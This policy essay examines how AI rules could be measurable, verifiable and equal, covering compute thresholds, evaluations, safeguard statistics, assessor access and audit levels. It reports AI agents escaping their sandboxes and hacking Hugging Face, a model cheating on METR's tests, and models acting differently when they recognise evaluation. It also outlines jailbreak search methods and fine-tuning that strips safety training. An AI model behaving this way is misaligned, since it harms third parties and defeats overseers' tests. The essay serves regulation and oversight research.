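# Measurable and Verifiable AI Regulation for Public and Private Research That Protects Sensitive Data

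## What would it mean for AI rules to be measurable, verifiable and equal?

AI regulation consists of the laws, standards and formal promises that governments and companies use to try to limit the harm artificial intelligence does. Much of the debate concerns frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. A common demand is that these developers' compliance be measurable, that outsiders be able to verify it, that the same rules bind public and private research, and that the checks not expose trade secrets, personal data or dangerous knowledge.

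Part of this demand goes back to work on "verifiable claims". *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) treated trust as evidence-based confidence in another party's claims, not a feeling about that party's character. It also warned that verifiable claims are only part of trustworthy development. Verifiability is likewise not enough for rules, because a rule can be fully verifiable and still aim at the wrong thing.

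### How a frontier model is trained, tested and used

A model consists of a very large set of numbers called weights. In training, computers run text and other data through the model and adjust the weights a little at a time to improve its predictions. Developers count this work in FLOP, or arithmetic operations on decimal numbers, and the total is the usual measure of a model's scale. Anyone who copies the finished weights has the model, so developers guard them closely.

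Developers then train the model further with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grading program scores the attempts, and the training process adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more common. Much of this training now involves agents, which are models that complete tasks in many steps using tools such as a web browser or a command line. Developers run agents in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that limit what the agents' code can access.

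Testing goes on throughout. An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do. Developers often run evaluations with the safeguards turned down, because they learn little about how well a model can hack if it refuses to try. Before anyone outside the company uses the model, the developer's own staff use it to write code or run experiments. Outsiders easily overlook this stage, called internal deployment. A powerful model may stay in it for months, and some models never leave it. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that audits should cover internal use because harm can arise even from a model that the developer never offers to outsiders.

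### Who checks whom

The developer builds the model and knows most about it. The regulator is the public body that enforces the rules. An outside assessor is a person or body, independent of the developer, that tests its models or checks its practices. The public carries much of the risk and sees only what the others publish. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) reduces the relationship to a "Prover", who declares what it has done and tries to prove compliance ("perhaps falsely"), and a "Verifier", who may be a government body or a third party. The possibility of false claims matters because a check that works only with honest developers is of little use.

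An evaluation produces a finding about a model, such as that it completed 60 of 100 hacking tasks, while an audit checks a developer's claims, systems and practices against a stated standard. An auditor would want to know whether the developer ran that evaluation on the model it is using now, whether anyone softened the result before it reached the board, and whether the promised safeguard was running on a given day. Brundage and colleagues include in an audit both assessing systems and practices against standards and confirming specific claims, such as a figure for computing power. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) gives another example of such a claim, that a developer trained a given model on a given dataset, which no capability test score could confirm or refute.

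### Three properties and one invented rule

A rule is **measurable** if a stated procedure produces a result that shows whether the developer has complied. It is **verifiable** if someone who does not trust the developer can confirm that result. It is **equal** if the same hazard triggers the same duty and the same check, whoever does the research.

A hypothetical rule might forbid using any model above capability X without safeguard Y. X could be success on half of a fixed set of 200 hacking exercises, with stated tools and a stated time limit. Y could be a monitoring program that reads every session and halts any agent that reaches outside its sandbox. An inspector would be allowed to rerun the exercises and read the session logs at any laboratory, whether a company, a university or a ministry runs it. Whether or not it is a good rule, it would be measurable, verifiable and equal, at least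 on paper.

If X is replaced with "a high level of hacking skill", the rule is not measurable. Say a laboratory runs the exercises and its model solves 94 of them. The inspector, who has full access, reruns them and also gets 94. The same wording and the same inspector apply to every other laboratory. Nobody can tell whether the laboratory needs the monitor, because the rule doesn't say whether 94 is "high". Two honest inspectors could write opposite reports from the same logs.

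If the rule has its threshold again but no inspector, each laboratory runs the exercises itself and reports its score. The procedure is clear, 94 is below 100, and every laboratory has the same duty. But an outsider cannot verify the score. A laboratory could report 94 after testing an older model, allowing less time than the rule provides, or keeping a stronger model on other machines without disclosing it. Nor can an outsider verify whether a laboratory above the threshold was running Y, since that would require the laboratory's own logs.

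Equality can fail with the threshold and the inspector both in place. Suppose the rule covers only models "offered to the public". A chatbot that solves 120 exercises needs the monitor, while the same weights in the hands of the developer's research staff do not, and neither does a government laboratory's model with the same score. There is a quieter way to lose equality too, where everyone has the duty but the company gets an inspector and the university signs a form. Equal does not mean identical treatment, though. A university model that solves ten exercises owes nothing under the invented rule, and that is as it should be. (Some people would exempt certain research even at equal hazard, which is a case for departing from equality and needs arguing as such.)

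Verifiability depends on measurability, because without a result there is nothing to confirm. Equality in practice depends on both, because nobody can show that two laboratories carry the same hazard without a way to measure it and a way to check the measurement.

Real laws have had the same problems. Reuel, Soder and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, reviewed policy texts from the EU, the US and China for requirements that went beyond what the available tools could do. The EU's AI Act calls for data sets with "appropriate statistical properties" and attention to possible biases, but this was hard to measure because there was no accepted way to turn fairness into a technical test. The Act also requires notice to the European Commission once a model's training passes 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. That threshold is a clear number, but they wrote that no method existed to verify whether someone was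 training a large model at all. Their survey describes the tools as of 2024, but the difference between a gap in measurement and a gap in verification does not depend on the date.

### The developer holds the evidence

To check compliance with the invented rule, an inspector would need the weights or a controlled way to run them, records that tie those weights to the model in use, a full list of the laboratory's models, and the session logs. All of this is on the developer's own systems.

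The central conflict in verifying AI rules is that the evidence that would settle whether a developer complies is very often evidence the developer has reason, good or bad, to withhold. Developers are not free to disclose some of it, because logs can contain personal data and a full record of tests on biological weapons or hacking might instruct an attacker. They choose to withhold other evidence because their training methods are valuable to competitors or the results are embarrassing. It is hard for outsiders to tell the two kinds of refusal apart.

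Brundage and colleagues hold that many details relevant to safety are legitimately confidential, and they note that developers already withhold their analyses of chemical, biological and nuclear threats. They expect this secrecy to grow, partly because developers may keep their most dangerous systems in-house. Publishing more therefore cannot be the whole answer. They propose borrowing from accounting, where an independent auditor reads the confidential books and publishes a conclusion that others can rely on. Companies already give this kind of access to financial auditors, prospective buyers and the security testers they hire to break into their systems.

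The analogy is fair, but accounting has settled standards and AI has few. Access to a frontier developer mostly depends on one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and the developer can influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Brundage and colleagues rank audits by how much the auditor has to take on trust. At the top of their scale, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company, which they say nobody can yet do. That level is close to what "someone who does not trust the developer" means in the definition above. Strict verifiability may be within reach for single claims, but by their account it is not yet possible for a whole company.

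The resources needed to check AI systems are also scarce outside the companies. In an opinion piece, *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, Hatheway (2026) writes that private owners hold nearly 80 percent of the world's AI computing power and that most of the researchers able to evaluate frontier systems work for the laboratories that build them. The 80 percent figure includes all private owners, so it overstates the share held by frontier developers. Her stronger point is that assessors without a relationship to a laboratory often cannot get full access to its models and training data.

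### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the fullest short account. In May and June, OpenAI began reinforcement-learning runs for several research models that it did not intend to release. In many of these runs, it gave the agents no internet access and no way to contact one another. The agents found a way to leave files for each other on an internal server that supplied software packages, and to make that server, which had an internet connection, send requests for them. An internal team noticed some of this in late May. The people who dealt with an outage of the server in early July did not know what it meant, and OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations after rebuilding the server.

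One of those evaluations was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden answer, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. OpenAI ran the tests with fewer safeguards than its public products have because it wanted to learn what the models could do. By 8 July agents stuck on the tasks had rebuilt their message board, and they began to look for solutions on other companies' systems. On 10 July one of them found exposed Hugging Face credentials. Over the next few days agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took some private data. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and the company traced the attack to its agents a day later.

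The invented rule would have covered the main model if it applied to all use, but not if it applied only on public release, because OpenAI never planned to release the model. However, if the rule applied to all use and Y included the safeguards of a public product, it would forbid the tests a developer uses to find out whether its model is above X. Letting Y mean strict containment during tests would presumably solve this, but containment failed in July.

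The aftermath shows how much the choice of evidence can matter. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, and Redwood Research, another independent research group, published a 91-page analysis on the same day as OpenAI's technical report. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked them to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), drawing on OpenAI's own report, states that the company had failed to act on several earlier warning signs. So for May and June, outsiders rely mainly on what OpenAI chose to disclose. To its credit, OpenAI disclosed a good deal, but a developer with more to hide could have commissioned a study of the same week.

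### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", the last two words being Trump's preferred name for AI. The National Law Review describes its four layers of control:

1. Each company monitors its models during training and deployment, above all for dangers in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry and for models that get into systems where they have no business.
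2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes what does not.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls and the monitoring work as intended.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports of both and makes sure that repairs follow.

None of this has legal force. The accord creates no penalty and puts no agency in charge, though according to its text it may make sense "over time" to turn the steps into law. Trump called it "morally binding". President Biden had already obtained voluntary safety commitments from a similar group of companies in 2023, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). Several states have meanwhile passed binding laws, and Illinois requires safety audits.

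The accord covers training, which a rule tied to public release would not, but it otherwise does little to meet the definitions. The auditor assesses whether controls work "as intended", and the company decides what is intended. Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, objected in MercoPress' *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord* (2026) that the companies may "define what counts as safety". The text doesn't specify who qualifies as an independent auditor or what methods the auditor should use, and the companies need not publish the reports. The accord refers to "every company", but only six signed, and other developers, universities and government laboratories have not made its commitments.

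There is a case for the loose wording. The National Law Review argues that a duty to have effective controls and independent tests may age better than a rule that prescribes exactly how to build a model. Because AI changes quickly, this is a serious argument against writing too many numbers into law, but not against publishing the standard. A developer can hardly measure itself against a procedure it has not seen. In June the president ordered a separate voluntary scheme for government review of frontier models before release. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported in August that the government was not publishing the rulebook and that smaller laboratories were unhappy about it.

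CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies in the accord agreed on 3 December to form the internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of the month, and to have "minimum internal standards" for their controls in place by 31 January 2027. Whether a company has hired an auditor by the deadline can be answered yes or no, but the auditor's criteria will depend on standards that the companies have not yet set.

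## What can a rule about AI measure?

Those who write the standards for the White House accord, or for a binding law in its place, can choose among four things to measure: the computation used to train a model, what the model can do in tests, how often its safeguards fail, and whether the developer followed required procedures. The choice matters because, as *Directions of Technical Innovation for Regulatable AI Systems* states, "A requirement that cannot be checked will not provide effective protection." But the quantities that are easiest to check tend to be the least directly related to harm.

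### Training compute

The EU and California both use training compute to pick out the most advanced models. For a large language model, a common approximation is:

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The parameters are the model's weights, and a token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. During training, the model's prediction for each token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more.

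Suppose a model uses 4 × 10<sup>11</sup> parameters on each token, and its developer trains it on 4 × 10<sup>13</sup> tokens. The formula gives 9.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, and this model is at 9.6 times that threshold. California's SB 53 applies above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, and the model is 4% short of that. If the developer then uses another 5% as much compute for reinforcement learning, the total rises to 1.008 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, which exceeds California's threshold too.

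The calculation uses only the "active" parameters because many large models send each token through just part of the network. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the formula for dense models, in which every token uses every parameter. For a model that stores 2 × 10<sup>12</sup> parameters but uses a fifth of them for each token, entering the total would give 4.8 × 10<sup>26</sup>, five times too high.

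Developers can also estimate compute from their hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the running time, the chips' peak speed and the average percentage of that speed they reached. The guidelines use a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second for Nvidia's H100 chip and assume it reaches 50% of that. On those figures, the model above would take 25,000 chips about 90 days to train. If the chips reached only 40%, they would have done 7.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations in that time. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the EU's Joint Research Centre, lists checking that the two methods agree as one possible way to verify a declared figure. This check is useful, but both estimates start from numbers that the developer supplies.

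The EU accepts any method that is accurate to within 30% in the developer's best judgement. If a developer reports 9.6 × 10<sup>25</sup>, the true figure could be anywhere from 6.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> to 1.25 × 10<sup>26</sup>. That range is entirely above the EU's line, but it includes values on both sides of California's. The report therefore can't show which side of California's line the model is on, because the 5% that decides this is much smaller than the possible error.

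The two laws also count different things, as a comparison of the guidelines with the text in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) shows:

| Computation | EU (line at 10<sup>25</sup>) | California (line at 10<sup>26</sup>) |
|---|---|---|
| Original training run | Counts | Counts |
| Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts |
| Generating private text to train on | Counts, including text the developer discards | Not mentioned |
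| Training a larger model for the new one to imitate | Does not count | Not mentioned |
| Evaluations | Do not count | Not mentioned |
| Answering users after release | Does not count | Does not count |

If the extra 5% goes to generating private training text rather than to reinforcement learning, the developer could argue that it is still below California's threshold, although the same work counts in the EU.

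The fourth row of the table leaves room for gaming. In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one. It might spend 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP training a large model that it keeps in-house, then release a small one whose own count stays below 10<sup>25</sup>. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes how developers can also get around the thresholds by training less and using more computation when the model runs, for example by letting it reason for longer or by sampling many answers. A capability that takes 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass may then need only 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP of training. Not every capability will allow such a reduction. None of the thresholds that *Beyond Training* reviews imposes any duty based on computation during use.

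All the figures are also self-reported. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that none of the jurisdictions it compared had an independent technical way to confirm a reported total. They also could not confirm that a developer had reported every training run, which would require accounting for whole computing clusters.

Compute thresholds go out of date quickly. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* puts the doubling time of frontier training compute at about six months. At that rate, frontier compute grows tenfold relative to a fixed threshold every 20 months. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that tens of models were likely to pass the EU's threshold within months. The Commission has the power to change the threshold but, he reported, had not committed to raising it despite calls from experts and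 EU governments. Erben and colleagues had recommended a threshold that catches only the 10 to 20 most advanced models. California law requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates every year from 2027 and to aim for definitions that people other than the developer can verify.

Compute still has advantages that no other measure shares. A developer can estimate it before training begins, and it tracks cost, so a compute threshold mostly exempts small laboratories. Erben and colleagues add that third parties such as cloud providers might be able to check it without seeing proprietary information, which is unusual for evidence about AI. They also concede that its link to capability has weakened as developers have moved more of the work to later stages of training and to the time of use. The earlier *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommended compute as an initial filter,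 and this still seems right. The EU does roughly that, since a developer above its threshold may try to show, with benchmark results among other evidence, that its model does not match the most advanced ones. A regulator can use the filter to choose which models to examine, but someone still has to find out what those models can do.

### Tested capability

Capability is harder to measure than the invented rule about hacking exercises made it look. Real evaluations involve many more choices, and the result can depend more on those choices than on the model.

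METR (2026) had this problem in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR usually measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR calculates this from over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. METR caught Sol cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the tests it had to pass, and in another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

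METR normally scores such attempts as failures, which put Sol's horizon at about 11.3 hours. If METR threw the attempts out, the estimate was 71 hours, and if it scored them as successes the estimate was over 270 hours. Suppose a law imposed extra duties at 24 hours. Sol would be under the line by METR's usual scoring and over it by either of the others, with the same model and the same recorded attempts. Even the usual scoring would not settle the matter, since its 95% confidence interval runs from 5 to 40 hours. (With the cheating attempts thrown out, the interval runs from 13 to 11,400 hours.)

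It isn't obvious which scoring method a law should use. If lawmakers worry about AI systems doing research without people, cheating should probably count as failure, because a model that cheats hasn't shown that it can do the work. If they worry about hacking, some of the cheating demonstrates the skill they want to measure. METR considered none of the three figures robust. It still concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend. That is a sensible expert judgement, but an inspector could not repeat it as a measurement.

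Estimates of time horizons were already imprecise, and cheating made the problem worse. For an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated a horizon of 162 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. If a law had set a threshold anywhere in that range, it would have been unclear whether the model exceeded it.

Another choice is the harness, the software around a model that feeds it information and manages its memory. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of interactive puzzles that people can solve. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation reported on the same day that Astra scored 62.7% with its standard harness and 99.9% with one that used memory-management features designed by OpenAI. The standard harness is fairer for comparing models from different companies, but the higher score is arguably more relevant to a safety threshold, because the hazard depends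 on what someone can do with the model and good tools. If a rule set a threshold of 90% without naming the harness, a developer could decide whether the rule applied by choosing which harness to use.

Developers have a reason to decide in their own favour. In advertising they want high scores, but a score that triggers legal duties is one they would rather keep low. They could allow less time, write poor instructions or use a weak harness, and every number they reported would be true. To prevent this, a rule could require testers to make a serious effort to bring out the model's best performance, but then it needs some way to measure the effort. (Proving that a developer ran a test as claimed is a separate problem.)

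A score may also fail to represent the skill that the test is supposed to measure, which is a problem of construct validity. SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI published in 2024, was for some time a standard test of programming ability. It contains 500 real software problems, and automatic tests decide whether the model has fixed each one. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, at least 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems, had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 16% of the whole benchmark. OpenAI also found that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training. A model could therefore fail a problem it had solved correctly or pass one by remembering the answer, and a threshold of, say, 90% would partly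 have measured memory.

Keeping test problems secret slows this kind of decay, but it also means fewer outsiders can check them for faults. Tests can also run out of hard problems. METR's figure of 270 hours for Sol is far beyond the range in which METR trusts its own tasks. Reuel and colleagues noted in 2024 that many risk scenarios had no evaluations. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, another study for the Joint Research Centre, found that safety benchmarks were still in development and proposed using them together with capability triggers. The Commission expects in its guidelines that outside evaluators' methods may at first be inconsistent with one another.

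### Models that recognise a test

Evaluators of AI models increasingly have to worry that a model will behave differently because it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets and asked them to judge whether each came from a test or from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for a simple human baseline.

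Recognising a test can change how a model behaves. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) found causal evidence that models take fewer covert actions, such as deliberately withholding information, when they are aware of being evaluated than when they are not. In its 2026 test of Sol, METR observed "substantial situational awareness" and reasoning about the evaluation environment.

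A model may behave differently when it recognises a test, which makes some results less reliable than others. A model that breaks into a test server can break into servers, even if it knew it was being tested. A low score or a clean record is weaker evidence, because the model may have held back or behaved unusually well. Regulators mostly need this weaker kind of evidence, since they want to know that a model is not dangerous.

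METR found Sol's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. METR could become more worried if future models show much less misbehaviour, since the models may have learned to avoid detection. A rule that rewarded developers for detecting fewer incidents could therefore favour models that hide their misbehaviour, or developers that don't look hard for it. METR writes that a traditional test before release can't settle whether this is happening, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

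### Safeguards

Under EU law, a developer may seek an exemption by arguing that its model lacks the capabilities of the most advanced ones, but the European Commission will not exempt a capable model because of its safeguards. Someone still has to test how well the safeguards work, and the natural way is to attack them and count the failures.

If a safeguard blocks all 3,000 dangerous requests that a tester sends to a model, its true failure rate may still be above zero. If that rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in 3,000 independent tests is (1 − *p*)<sup>3000</sup>. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.1%, so the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than about 0.1%. Statisticians shorten this calculation to the "rule of three", which puts the 95% upper bound at about 3/*n* after *n* tests without a failure.

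At ten million uses a day, a failure rate of 0.1% would mean 10,000 failures a day. The true number may be far lower, or even zero, but 3,000 tests without a failure can't rule out 10,000. To lower the bound to one failure a day, the tester would need 30 million such tests.

The bound rests on several assumptions:

- **The tests are independent.** If the 3,000 requests are variations on 30 basic tricks, the tester may really have done something closer to 30 tests, and the bound rises to about 10%.
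- **The tests resemble real use.** The figure of 10,000 applies only if all ten million uses are like the test requests. If one use in 10,000 is a dangerous request, there are 1,000 such requests a day and the bound is one failure a day. But real attackers don't pick requests at random. They look for the trick that works and then repeat it.
- **The tester recognises every failure.** A grader that misses half of the harmful answers can make a poor safeguard look perfect.
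- **The safeguard stays the same.** After a change to the model or its filters, the old result no longer describes the system in use.

Developers can also game the last of these. A developer might run 3,000 tests, find two failures, block those two requests and run the same tests again. The second run would find no failures but would show little about requests that nobody has tried, so the tester needs fresh requests each time. Even without gaming, a result may hold only until someone publishes a new way to get around the filter.

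A monitor should be judged on both the attacks it misses and its false alarms, because one that flags everything misses no attacks. If a monitor wrongly flags 1% of ten million sessions a day, its operators have 100,000 false alarms to review daily. *Directions of Technical Innovation for Regulatable AI Systems* warns that tracking many indicators at once can overwhelm engineers with false positives. A better test would plant known violations among ordinary sessions and record how many reach a person and how long that takes. At Hugging Face, about nine days passed between an agent's discovery of the exposed credentials and the alarm from OpenAI's monitoring. A rule could limit that delay, and an inspector could measure it without judging how dangerous the model was.

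### "Acceptable levels of catastrophic risk"

Some lawmakers want to regulate the danger itself. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* quotes the phrase "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk" from the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress that would have an independent organisation judge whether a developer's safety protocols are rigorous enough. To measure compliance with such a standard, the organisation would need to know what counts as a catastrophe, how likely one can acceptably be, and how to estimate the likelihood for a given model.

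AGORA's text of SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in damage, and involves a model doing one of several listed things, such as evading its developer's control. But the risk only has to be "foreseeable and material", and the definition sets no numerical threshold for how much risk is too much.

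A legislature could cap the chance of catastrophe at, for example, 1 in 10,000 per model per year. By the rule of three, developers could demonstrate compliance from experience only after 30,000 model-years without a catastrophe, which is infeasible. The alternative is to break the catastrophe into steps, estimate the probability of each and multiply them. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, notes that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission quantifies risks in a similar way, but for a limited set of accidents that could damage a reactor's core.

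For AI, the list of possible accidents is much longer and the data are much poorer. Karnofsky writes that to estimate the risk that a model helps someone make a biological weapon, one would want to know which steps of the work it speeds up, for which people and by how much, and whether they could steal the weights. In 2024 there were no such incidents to study. The Hugging Face intrusion has since provided a case of a different danger, but a single case isn't enough to estimate a frequency. If an assessor multiplies five such probabilities and each could be off by a factor of three, the product could be up to 243 times too high or too low. The exercise may still be worth doing because it shows which step matters most, but a regulator can't use it to determine whether a model's risk is below 1 in 10,000.

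As written, the phrase has the same defect as "a high level of hacking skill" in the invented rule. An agency could fix it by publishing a list of capability tests, maximum failure rates and required procedures, and declaring that a developer who meets them all has an acceptable level of risk. The agency would still have to judge whether the list matched that level, but it would do so once and in public, instead of leaving each assessor to judge in private.

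### Required procedures

A rule can require developers to take specific steps to address a danger that nobody can measure. SB 53 mostly takes this approach. A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days. It must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them, and regularly send the state summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Most of these duties are either met or not met by a set date, which makes them far more precise than a time horizon. They also go out of date slowly, because a duty to report incidents still makes sense as models change.

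Karnofsky gives another reason to start with procedures. Mature risk management could take decades, and he does not want to halt AI development until then or leave it unrestricted. He proposes that companies adopt early commitments of the form "if a model can do this, we will do that", try them out and revise them often, much as they do with their products. Critics should then focus less on how rigorous the first version is and more on how often companies revise it and whether they eventually resolve the questions they listed as open. Procedures also leave records, which regulators will need to write better measures.

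The standard objection is that all this measures paperwork. A California Assembly analysis of SB 53 acknowledged that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures" and that developers need only explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. Each developer sets its own capability thresholds, so one with a lax framework can comply while a stricter competitor breaks the law by missing one of its own targets. The law might also encourage vague promises, since they are hard to break. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) similarly warned that the AI Act could remain "largely a set of obligations on paper" if the Commission did not use the powers to investigate and fine that it gained in August.

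SB 53 partly addresses this. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and it forbids large developers from misstating their compliance with their own frameworks. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt. These prohibitions give the documents some force if someone is able to notice a false statement.

The objection is strongest against rules that a document alone can satisfy, such as "The developer has a procedure for escalating security warnings." An inspector would learn more by asking what happened to a particular warning. For example, one OpenAI team noticed signs of trouble weeks before the Hugging Face intrusion. The inspector could ask whether word of those signs should have reached the people who dealt with the server outage in July, and where it stopped. These are also questions about procedure, and the inspector could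 answer them from messages and incident records if the developer gave access.

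## What must an outside assessor see, and which of it is sensitive?

An inspector needs a developer's messages and incident records to find out what happened to a security warning, but needs the model itself to find out how well it hacks. People in the field call both "access", but a developer might reasonably grant one and refuse the other.

### Degrees of access

With black-box access, an assessor can send inputs to a model and read its outputs, much as a customer does. Grey-box access also lets the assessor see some of the model's internals, such as the probability it assigns to each possible next token, or some of its activations, which are the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an answer. With white-box access, the assessor can examine everything in the model, including the weights and the gradients, which indicate how a small change to the input or the weights would change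 the output. The assessor can also fine-tune the model by training it further on new examples.

Casper, Kolt and colleagues took these terms from software testing and added two of their own in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). "Outside-the-box" access covers the material around the model, such as code, documentation, training data and the developer's test results. "De facto white-box" access lets the assessor run any analysis on the weights without being able to copy them. Brundage and colleagues add staff interviews, meeting notes, incident reports and records of how the company used its computing power.

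Researchers use these labels differently. Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning as white-box access. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) count fine-tuning on the assessor's own data as grey-box. Their black-box category also includes versions of the model without safety training and the option to switch off its filters. An assessor who reports only "black-box access" could therefore have had either an ordinary chat window or a model with no safeguards, which would support very different conclusions.

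### The case against testing from the outside only

When Casper and colleagues wrote in early 2024, outside assessors of proprietary models had mostly had black-box access, as far as the public knew. Some in the industry wanted to keep it that way. Google told the EU in 2021 that there would "always be better methods" than access to source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues called this claim unsubstantiated.

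Their main argument is that a model has far too many possible inputs for anyone to try. An assessor who finds a failure has proved that it exists, but an assessor who finds none has learned little about the inputs that remain. Access to the inside gives the assessor better ways to search:

- With gradients, a program can calculate which changes to a prompt would make a forbidden answer more likely, make those changes and repeat. The resulting prompts often look like gibberish, so a human tester would probably never try them. Some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from running such a search on openly available models and reusing the prompts.
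- An assessor can alter the activations directly. This can expose a failure, such as a hidden trigger that someone planted in training, even if the assessor cannot find the input that sets it off.
- Fine-tuning can reveal knowledge that a model has but refuses to share. Researchers had found that a small number of harmful examples could almost entirely undo a model's safety training.

Looking inside can sometimes provide evidence that a problem is absent. Suppose an assessor wants to know whether a model panders to its users' politics. With black-box access, the assessor can only compare many answers. With white-box access, the assessor can train a simple classifier to guess the user's politics from the model's activations. If the classifier does no better than chance, the model may not be representing the user's politics at all, in which case it can't be adjusting its answers to them. (The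 classifier may also just be too weak, and Casper and colleagues concede that such methods are imperfect.)

Documents and data help assessors interpret results. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, give the example of GPT-4 drawing a unicorn in a specialised graphics language. The drawing looked impressive, but less so to anyone who knew that the training data might include many similar ones.

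*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the necessary minimum. Black-box tests work on any kind of model, carry fewer security risks and reflect how the system would behave in practice. This is compatible with Casper and colleagues' view, since the minimum may not be enough. How much more access an assessor needs depends on the claim. To support the claim that a model can't do something dangerous, an assessor must search hard for that capability, which usually takes deeper access.

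Even a little grey-box access can save a lot of work. Suppose a model has a 3% chance of choosing the dangerous option in a multiple-choice question. An assessor who asks the question 100 times will see that choice about three times, and the estimated rate will have a standard error of 1.7 percentage points. Reducing the error to 0.1 points would take about 29,000 attempts. An assessor who can see the model's probabilities can read off the 3% after asking once. This access is less useful for long tasks, which have no single answer to look up.

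Charnock and colleagues add that an assessor needs information and time as well as access to the model. None of the three is a good substitute for another. An assessor with the full training data may still be unable to find a hidden trigger by querying the model, and one with white-box access can't do much with it in a few days. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators had about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

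Charnock and colleagues propose black-box access for minor updates, grey-box access for large jumps in capability, and white-box access where the decision to release a model depends on the result. They report that as of January 2026 no outside evaluator had tried white-box methods on a closed model, so the evidence that these methods find more comes mostly from open models. It probably applies to closed models too, since they work in broadly similar ways, but nobody has measured how much more an assessor would find.

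### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues first decide what conclusion an audit should support, then determine what access the audit needs. They rank audits on a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

**AAL-1, limited assurance.** The auditor examines one system, usually for a few weeks and at most a few months. The auditor queries several versions of the model, with safety filters on and off, reads the model's reasoning and interviews a few key staff, but takes most other things on the company's word. The audit can find dangerous capabilities that show up in standard tests, as well as glaring gaps between the company's policies and its documents. It can't find systems the company doesn't mention. Brundage and colleagues call one version of this error "portfolio blindness", in which an audit correctly finds the best-known product safe while a riskier model runs elsewhere in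 the company. They estimate, very roughly, that an audit at this level costs $300,000 to $600,000, and they consider it the peak of current practice.

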